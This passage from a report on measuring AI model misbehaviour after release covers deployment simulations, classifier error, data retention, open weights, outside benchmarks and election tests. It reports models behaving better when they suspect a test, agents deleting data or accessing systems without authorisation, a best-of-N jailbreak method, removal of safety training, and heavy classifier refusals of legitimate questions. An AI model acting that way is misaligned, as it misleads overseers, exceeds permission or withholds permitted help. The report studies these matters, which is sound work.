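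OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. That is good enough for many decisions. A prediction this accurate would show whether a fault will affect thousands of people or millions, but not whether a new model is 20% safer than the old one.

### Why the simulations went wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated conditions differ from real use, or because users write different things to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Any gap between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the simulated conditions. Differences in conditions caused the largest errors. If the simulated conditions had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

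The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from ChatGPT's own. They have since replaced that software, so later forecasts should be better if they are right. OpenAI's next forecasts haven't yet shown this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 of that model's responses would break the harassment policy before other safeguards acted, and called the method "still experimental". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, said OpenAI had changed the method too much to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts.

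In the July card, OpenAI estimated harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 in 100,000, but found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in this category when it simulated both models. Most of the apparent improvement since April therefore probably comes from the new method. OpenAI compared the two simulations with each other, not with real traffic, so that any bias they shared would largely cancel out. The two significant changes were a predicted rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a predicted fall in bad responses about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of categories, so about one unchanged category in ten would have looked changed by chance.

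Agents are harder to simulate. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and a developer can't test a model by letting it do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

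Even a perfect simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where faults are likely and correcting for this afterwards, which requires the developer to know where those faults are likely. If 1% of traffic carried nearly all the risk, a million conversations from that 1% should contain about ten cases of the one-in-10-million fault, as many as 100 million ordinary conversations.

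The simulation also regenerates only one response, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. It might therefore miss a habit that builds up over a conversation, such as flattery that grows as the model's own compliments accumulate. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but those trials measured averages over ordinary traffic, where long emotional conversations are probably a small share.

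### When access changes the traffic

Past conversations come from people who had access under the rules at the time. A cheaper plan brings in new people, a higher limit allows longer conversations, and a new tool prompts requests that nobody made before. Any of these can change how often users meet the behaviour, even if the forecast was accurate for the earlier conversations.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 responses about work and 100 of 100,000 about personal problems. If 80% of subscribers' messages concern work and the rest concern personal problems, the forecast based on subscribers is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 28 in 100,000. The company then opens the model to free users, who write about work in only 40% of their messages. Their rate is 64 in 100,000, more than twice the forecast, although the model hasn't changed.

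A developer who expects this can weight the simulated results to match the new users. OpenAI would have some basis for doing so, because it knows what free users ask its other models. But weighting can't help with requests that are missing from the old traffic. For example, a developer could replay last month's conversations with a new shopping tool switched on, but few of those users would have asked ChatGPT to buy anything.

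OpenAI changed its access policy during the study. The GPT-5.1 conversations date from 12 November to 9 December 2025. The GPT-5.2 sample begins on 11 December, the day OpenAI removed the router for Free and Go users, which probably changed the mix of people using Thinking models. Of the 13 large changes, the simulation got the direction of only one wrong. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, but it rose by about 70%. The policy change may have contributed to this miss, but so may errors in the simulation.

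Traffic also varies without a new model or plan. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt probably caused some of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest basing predictions on the most recent conversations, which would also reflect the latest access rules.

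Old conversations from other users are still somewhat useful for forecasting. The researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a fairly modest increase given how much ChatGPT and its users had changed. This suggests that a moderate change in who has access won't make a forecast useless for ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence about agents, since WildChat contains only chat.

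The study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who has opted out of having their data used to improve models. Someone who uploads a medical report, or asks a pharmacy's chatbot built on the API about a dose, may therefore meet a behaviour at a very different rate from the forecast.

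Defaults also determine which settings are worth testing. For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which it said account for the vast majority of use. If OpenAI later raised the default, those results would apply to fewer users.

### Models that recognise tests

Forecasts also go wrong if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. A model may therefore pass a test only because it recognised the test.

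Replaying real conversations should make a test harder for the model to recognise, because real users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by using a separate copy of the model to label each conversation as a test or not. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, often because of giveaways such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. They also looked for reasoning that mentioned a test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). This appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. The rate in simulated traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

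Other researchers have tried to disguise conventional tests. *StealthEval* scores prompts on a scale from test-like to deployment-like and has a language model rewrite them to sound more natural. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists another approach, which is to give models less information about testing during training. These methods may make a test harder to recognise, but they can't measure how often real users write such prompts, so they don't forecast how often users will meet a behaviour.

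The results for newer agents are less reassuring than those for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. But the judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real only 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was probably somewhat easier to recognise than the best earlier one.

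In this simulation, Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol took 73. Neither took an action of the most severe kind, which is part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/N rule, 54,218 runs without such an action are still consistent with a rate of up to about one in 18,000. OpenAI cautions that the results are mainly evidence about use inside the company, because its customers give the models different tasks.

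The 9.6% matters more if it includes many of the runs in which Astra would otherwise have misbehaved. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and its suspicions were spread evenly over all tasks, the simulation would miss only about a tenth of the bad actions. But a model may be most suspicious when a task offers an obvious chance to misbehave. If it recognised 80% of those tasks as tests and behaved perfectly in them, the real rate would be five times the forecast. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion doesn't seem to explain its advantage.

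A model can also recognise a test without writing this down. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than the measured rate suggests. In Apollo's own tests, which used invented scenarios, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

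## What developers can see after release

Once people are using a model, its developer can see what they ask it instead of guessing. Real conversations can reveal faults that no test covered, and they contain fewer cues that could make a model behave as if it were being tested. But nobody can read billions of messages a day, and the developer doesn't store some customers' messages.

### From conversations to a rate

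To estimate how often something happens, a provider usually draws a random sample of messages, removes personal details, has a language model classify the messages, and compares some of the classifications with human judgement. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed identifying details, and a model then sorted each message by topic and purpose, without any researcher reading the text. The model also saw the ten messages before each sampled one, because a request such as "10 more" can't be understood on its own.

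The researchers checked the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chats that people could read and label themselves. But WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's, so the classifiers may do worse on ChatGPT traffic.

The study measured what people ask for, but the same procedure can measure how often a model behaves in a particular way if the classifier grades the model's responses instead. With a sample this large, chance has little effect on the measured rates of all but the rarest behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in 7 of every 10,000 messages would appear about 770 times, and random variation would rarely change that count by more than 7%.

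Estimating the share of users who discuss a topic requires sampling by user. Chatterji and colleagues also drew up to six messages from each of a group of users. But if someone sends 100 messages and mentions a suicide plan in one, six randomly chosen messages have only a 6% chance of including it. A provider that wants to know how many people are in danger therefore has to classify everything its sampled users write.

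*Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, now called Anthropic Insights. Claude answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back, then groups similar answers and describes each group. Analysts see only the descriptions and the counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used the tool on roughly 250,000 conversations.

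A badly worded question can easily go unnoticed because nobody reads the conversations. Some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, and Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. Counting those answers as faults would greatly overestimate harm.

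The privacy protections also hide rare behaviour. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from these summaries, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, too few to meet that minimum. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though they couldn't identify any users. Higher minimums will protect people better but will hide more rare behaviours unless the samples grow too.

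These datasets also leave out a good deal of use. OpenAI still publishes consumer figures, for instance in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), but they cover only some of its products.

| Dataset | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues' classified messages | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business, Enterprise and Education; users who gave an age under 18, were logged out or had opted out of training; deleted conversations; banned accounts |
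| OpenAI's consumer data, early 2026 | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Codex, enterprise and education products |
| Anthropic's research pilot | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including some Claude Code use | Team, Enterprise and API |

People excluded from ChatGPT usage data may meet different faults from those included. Someone in a crisis may use ChatGPT without logging in, or delete the conversation afterwards. Excluding banned accounts also removes much of the worst misuse. Use can also move to products the data don't cover. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to around 5% a year later, possibly because programming had moved to the API and coding agents. A fault in answers about code would then seem to become rarer in the ChatGPT data, even if it was spreading in the API and coding agents.

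### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI published the best-known estimates of this kind on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The Decoder converted the weekly shares into numbers of people by assuming roughly 800 million users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Claimed fall in poor responses |
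|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | About 80% |

The groups overlap, so together they include at most about 3 million people. For suicide, the share of messages covers both explicit and implicit signs, while the share of users covers only explicit ones. None of the figures counts diagnoses.

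These figures also describe what users wrote, so they don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI didn't publish the share of poor responses, only that it fell by 65% after an update to the default model on 3 October. If 10% of responses to people in distress had been poor before the update, 3.5% would still be poor after it, and if 40% had been poor, 14% would be. OpenAI also counted as poor any response that didn't fully comply with its guidelines, which could mean anything from a clumsy phrase to dangerous encouragement.

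OpenAI and outside clinicians developed detailed guides to signs of distress and to good and bad responses. The company then measured the update in three ways. The falls of 65% to 80% are its estimates from live traffic. On hard test conversations, automated graders found that compliance with the guidelines rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania (89% fewer failures), from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm (61% fewer), and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance (94% fewer). Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o.

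These results all point to an improvement, but its size is uncertain. The clinicians used an older model as their baseline, which may explain part of the gap. They also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even expert grading is imprecise. All the evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI or from clinicians working with it, although the study of psychotic prompts independently suggests that the earlier models needed improvement.

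The update made the model slightly worse in other areas. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the rate of invented answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. If the same happened in ordinary use, users of the default model, including the great majority who never discussed their mental health, would have seen slightly more invented answers.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the weekly shares. If they had stayed the same while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, they would represent 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other groups. Later figures measure something else. For example, the table gives the share of messages in which users showed signs of emotional reliance, while the deployment simulation study gives the rate of responses in which the model encouraged it.

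### Why rare categories are hard to count

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these figures considerably. One reason is false alarms, which also account for most of the sessions that safeguard classifiers flag. If p is now the true share of users who show a sign, and h and f are again the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates, the measured share is

q = p × h + (1 − p) × f

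Suppose 0.07% of users show the sign (p), the classifier detects 80% of them (h), and it wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else (f). The last two figures are invented. The measured share (q) is then about 0.106%, roughly 50% higher than the true share, even though the classifier is right about 99.95% of users without the sign. If f rose to 0.1%, perhaps because a popular novel got people writing stories about madness, the measured share would rise to 0.156%. The provider would see a 47% increase in distress although the true share had not changed. The same error would hardly affect a common category such as practical guidance, which accounts for 29% of ChatGPT use.

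A provider that knows both error rates can correct the estimate with

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

But the correction depends heavily on f. If the provider believed that f was 0.03% when it was really 0.05%, it would calculate the true share as 0.095% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it didn't publish error rates with its figures.

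Human reviewers can estimate how many of the flags are right by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, only about one unflagged user in 7,000 is a missed case, so reviewers who checked 10,000 unflagged users would expect to find one or two.

A classifier's false flags can distort a count of users more than a count of messages. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and the provider counts every user with at least one flagged message. It would then wrongly count 0.026% of people who send 26 messages, more than a third of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. Someone who sends 500 messages would have a 0.5% chance of being wrongly counted, so heavy users would appear more distressed simply because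 they write more.

Classifiers can also miss a person whose individual messages all look ordinary. In a 2026 post, OpenAI said that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages, and called recognising them a difficult, long-term challenge.

The claimed fall in poor responses is less vulnerable to these errors than the weekly shares are, because an error that affects both versions of a model equally largely cancels out. But if the update taught the model to use phrases that the grading model tends to score highly, the error would differ between the versions, and the measured fall would exceed the real one.

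### What each access route reveals

A provider can apply these methods only to conversations it can analyse. The rules in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and its other documentation show how much this varies for a single family of models.

| Route | Who keeps the conversations | What Anthropic can analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | Anthropic | Patterns over time |
| Team and Enterprise chat | Anthropic, under the customer's retention settings | Patterns over time, though its research pilot left them out |
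| API with 30-day retention | Anthropic | Patterns over a month |
| API with the older form of zero data retention | Nobody at Anthropic, with exceptions for flagged content and legal duties | Each request as it arrives |
| API with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Patterns over time, through automated systems only |
| Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | The cloud provider or the customer | Little directly, because the cloud provider handles the data |

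How much a developer can see after release can depend on the access route, even when the seller is the same. A company can get Claude from Amazon through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data, or through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon does. If Claude gave the same wrong answer about a medicine on both services, Anthropic could find the Claude Platform answer in its own records but might depend on Amazon or the customer to report the Bedrock one.

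Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, and it keeps safety classifier results for customers with zero data retention, so it can count the problems it already looks for. But if it discovers a new kind of fault, it can't search these customers' unflagged conversations from last month for earlier cases, because they have been deleted. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery when GPT-4o became sycophantic. A company in that position could look for flattery in stored consumer chats but not in traffic it had deleted.

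### Anthropic's 30-day retention rule

Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero data retention on its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The change did not affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

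The rule exists because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each has a 0.5% chance of getting through, 500 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. A system can recognise these attempts as one campaign only if it keeps the requests after checking them. Questions about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another might also be a sign of an attack, an example OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

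Anthropic tried to limit the loss of privacy. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

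Many business customers still objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and cites the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, among the reasons. The GDPR doesn't forbid all storage, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when another company holds a business's confidential data, the business may have to notify its own customers and change contracts. In some fields, only trained and authorised people may see the material.

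Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company said data retention posed "real risks to our business success" but was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the policy an "unforced error" because OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change the policy once it saw the effect on revenue.

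On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which store conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems search them for patterns of misuse and send warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, which meant Anthropic had suspended a safeguard for them that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. This may have been a reasonable risk with established banks, which are unlikely to be attackers, although criminals can steal a bank's login details.

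The replacement reached public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each warning is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The system can also detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into a database its user never asked it to open. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the whole system.

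OpenAI had chosen a similar design called Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It analyses related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to them. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account, while the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic's system relies more on the customer to follow up, which makes sense if an outsider has stolen an employee's login details but would work less well if the people who receive the warning are involved in the misuse.

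Both systems monitor for serious misuse and dangerous actions by agents, so they may miss a pharmacy chatbot that gives wrong doses. Even the original 30-day rule was for safety monitoring, and Anthropic didn't present it as a way to measure ordinary faults.

### Open-weight copies

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer receives no usage data from that copy. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The weights became public on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Moonshot can monitor use on its own servers, but it can't see whether someone elsewhere trains the missing material back in, connects the result to an agent and shares it under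 another name.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that a safety test of the original model reveals little about how modified copies behave. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Newer safeguards may be harder to remove, but the developer would still not know whether anyone had removed them. Toh and Jain conclude that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the most capable models.

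They also acknowledge that open weights allow independent audits and reproducible research. An outsider with enough computing power can send Kimi K3.1 Pro a million prompts, examine its internal activity, and repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model. ChatGPT's users can't count on repeating a test this way, because OpenAI may have replaced the model by then. Open weights may well be better than a provider's private monitoring for finding out whether a model has a fault.

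When a model's weights are openly released, it is hard to find out how many people encounter a fault. A test gives the behaviour rate on the tester's prompts, but nobody knows how many people use each copy or what they ask. Download counts help little, since one copy may serve a million customers and another may never run. Companies that host copies can count their own traffic and could together produce a partial estimate, but it would leave out everyone who runs the model privately.

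### Complaints, incidents and denominators

Classifiers detect only the problems they were designed to detect, so providers also need ways to learn about others. User complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery and the bugs in Claude Code. A complaint is useful only if the provider can tell which configuration produced the answer. Users may not know whether the app switched models, so the complaint form should record the configuration automatically.

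Some people affected by a model have no account and no transcript. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Victims of such incidents need a public way to contact the company, and the company needs logs to trace the action to a model. Developers learn of other cases through lawsuits. OpenAI has said that a California court combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Developers can learn from a lawsuit in detail how one person came to harm, but not how common the harm is.

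To turn reports into a rate, a provider needs a denominator, such as the number of messages or users in the same period. That number can be slightly wrong. Chatterji and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's user counts include some people twice, because they have two accounts or use two devices without logging in.

A larger problem is that most people who encounter a fault never report it, and some groups report more than others. Suppose the provider of the hypothetical service, with 95 million free users and 5 million paying users, receives the following complaints in a week.

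| Invented figures, per week | Free | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 190 | 100 |
| Messages | 950 million | 250 million |
| Complaints per million messages | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Actual encounters | 285,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of encounters reported | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 250 |

The paid model produces faults only a third as often as the free one, but paying users are six times as likely to report a fault, perhaps because they expect more or use the service for work. The paid model therefore receives twice as many complaints per message, which makes it seem more faulty than the free one.

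A provider can estimate the number of unreported cases by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose complaints reveal 200 cases, a classifier finds 300, and 20 cases appear in both groups. Complaints found one in 15 of the classifier's cases. If they found the same share of all cases, there were about 3,000 in total. This assumes that a case found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. The most blatant cases probably attract both complaints and classifier flags, so the true total is likely to be higher.

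With zero data retention, the numbers needed to calculate a complaint rate may be split between two companies. If a pharmacy runs a chatbot on the model, the provider knows how many requests the chatbot sent, because it bills for them, and the pharmacy knows how many customers complained about a wrong dose. Neither can calculate the model's complaint rate across all pharmacies unless the pharmacies share their counts.

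## What outside testers can measure

Journalists, academics and benchmark companies can't see a provider's logs, so they study a model by sending it prompts and grading the answers. They can measure a behaviour rate for the prompts they chose and the configuration that answered, but not exposure, because they don't know how many people ask similar questions. Sometimes they also don't know which configuration answered, as several testers found with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

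### How testers scored Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a test question, Claude's apps passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8, while the API refused it unless the tester had turned fallback on. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares how four organisations dealt with this.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), which evaluated the model before launch with Anthropic's cooperation, included Opus 4.8's fallback answers in the model's score. Fallback occurred on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, mostly on science questions. The combined score of 64.9 was the highest of any model. Anthropic had estimated that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure counts sessions rather than tasks, and the index probably contains more hard science than ordinary use does.

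Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways, once including Opus 4.8's answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures hardly changed the overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), fallback mainly affected four benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5 fell from second place (93.18%) to 94th (55.56%).

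These two GPQA scores show roughly how often Fable 5 refused. Opus 4.8 must have accounted for the 37.62-point difference, so Fable 5 refused at least that share of the questions. It answered 55.56% correctly, so it refused at most 44.44%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore at least 89%. The model in 94th place was good at science, but its classifiers blocked it from answering about four questions in ten.

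Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those on which its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group and 17.6% for the second. The switch seems to have caused much of this drop, although the groups contain different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the first group and 24.0% of all tasks, which suggests that the diverted tasks were no harder for that model. The evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but its overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, so they presumably counted refusals differently from diversions.

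The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests at launch because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. If private questions leaked into training data, later models could score well from memory. The foundation did test another Anthropic model, Opus 5, on some of its private questions in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

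### What each score means

A later test shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a score on the same tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. The score was 85.02% with their help and 79.03% if those 23 tasks counted as failures. That is 227 and 211 passes, so 16 of the 23 tasks succeeded with help. The third score below is calculated from the same numbers.

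| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the result | 85.0% | What someone gets with fallback on |
| Count as failures | 79.0% | What a developer gets without fallback |
| Leave out | 86.5% | How well Fable 5.1 does on tasks it is allowed to finish |

The first score describes a user only if the user's requests resemble the benchmark.

Leaving tasks out can also change which model comes first. Tessl, a company that sells software for coding agents, compared two models on 917 tasks and found that Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. It had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Scoring those refusals as zero would lower Fable 5's average to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead if it averaged more than about 32 on the same 26 tasks.

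None of the three scores measures what the underlying model could do without classifiers. A government needs that figure to judge how dangerous a stolen copy would be. Testing Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could have provided it, but these testers had no access because Anthropic hadn't released that version to the public.

### Why an API test may not describe the app

Benchmark testers usually use the API because they can send thousands of prompts automatically. A developer's own app adds a system prompt, tools, search and safeguards, and may use a different reasoning level. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai and was still working on a fix in training. An API test without that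 prompt could therefore find a fault that users of Claude's app rarely encountered. The same test would more accurately reflect the behaviour of a pharmacy's chatbot that used the API with its own instructions.

Reasoning levels cause a similar problem. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both ran Fable 5 at maximum effort, but most people keep the default settings. The resulting scores are closer to the best a customer could get than to what a typical customer received.

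The software that runs the model through a task, often called a harness, can matter even more. The biology software company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one biology benchmark with a harness called Pi, and 16.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. But for Opus 5, Claude Code had the higher refusal rate on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so testers can't use a standard correction to convert results from one harness to another.

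Results also go out of date. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June version of Fable 5 with the one that returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. On a software engineering benchmark, the July version scored 54.8%, roughly 10 points lower than the June version. Most of the loss was in debugging from system logs and similar data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a benchmark of professional office work, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

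Testers can use different settings for different models. OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's score for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported a better one using a newer API and two extra settings. François Chollet, who created the test, accepted such differences "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported" (quoted by The Decoder).

### The October 2026 election test

Before the US midterm elections, the research firm Dewey Digital tested seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The firm took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The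 rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results from the web version.

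The reply weakens the objection, but how much depends on how many answers were compared. With 100 answers from each interface, even a gap between error rates of 33% and 22% could plausibly be due to chance. If the developer interface did give worse answers, voters could still get them through other companies' products that use it. Testers knew about this problem well before 2026. The organisers of an earlier test with about 50 experts, described in the Las Vegas Sun, used developer interfaces and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the web versions.

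Timing also complicates the results. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would use official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). A similar feature was live in ChatGPT by 20 October (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). At the end of the month, ChatGPT could have answered a question about a registration deadline using a source it had lacked at the start. A test run through the API may not include such a feature at all.

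Other tests that year produced higher figures, but they counted different things. Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. In May, the research company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections (Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)). The difference between 36% in May and 13.9% in October can't be read as progress, because the questions, products and definitions all differed. The rate also depends on the definition within the October sample, where only 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

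Gardner reported that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An error rate based only on completed answers would leave out this difference, even though a voter who gets no answer may also miss a deadline.

Outside testers also can't tell how many voters received wrong answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app in one week were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the total number of conversations per day stayed about the same, election conversations rose roughly tenfold. Wrong answers would have risen by the same factor if the error rate was constant. A product with a lower error rate may also give more wrong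 answers than its competitors if it receives more questions. At the October error rates, ChatGPT would have given more wrong answers than Claude if it received more than about 3.3 times as many voting questions.

### Checking which model answered

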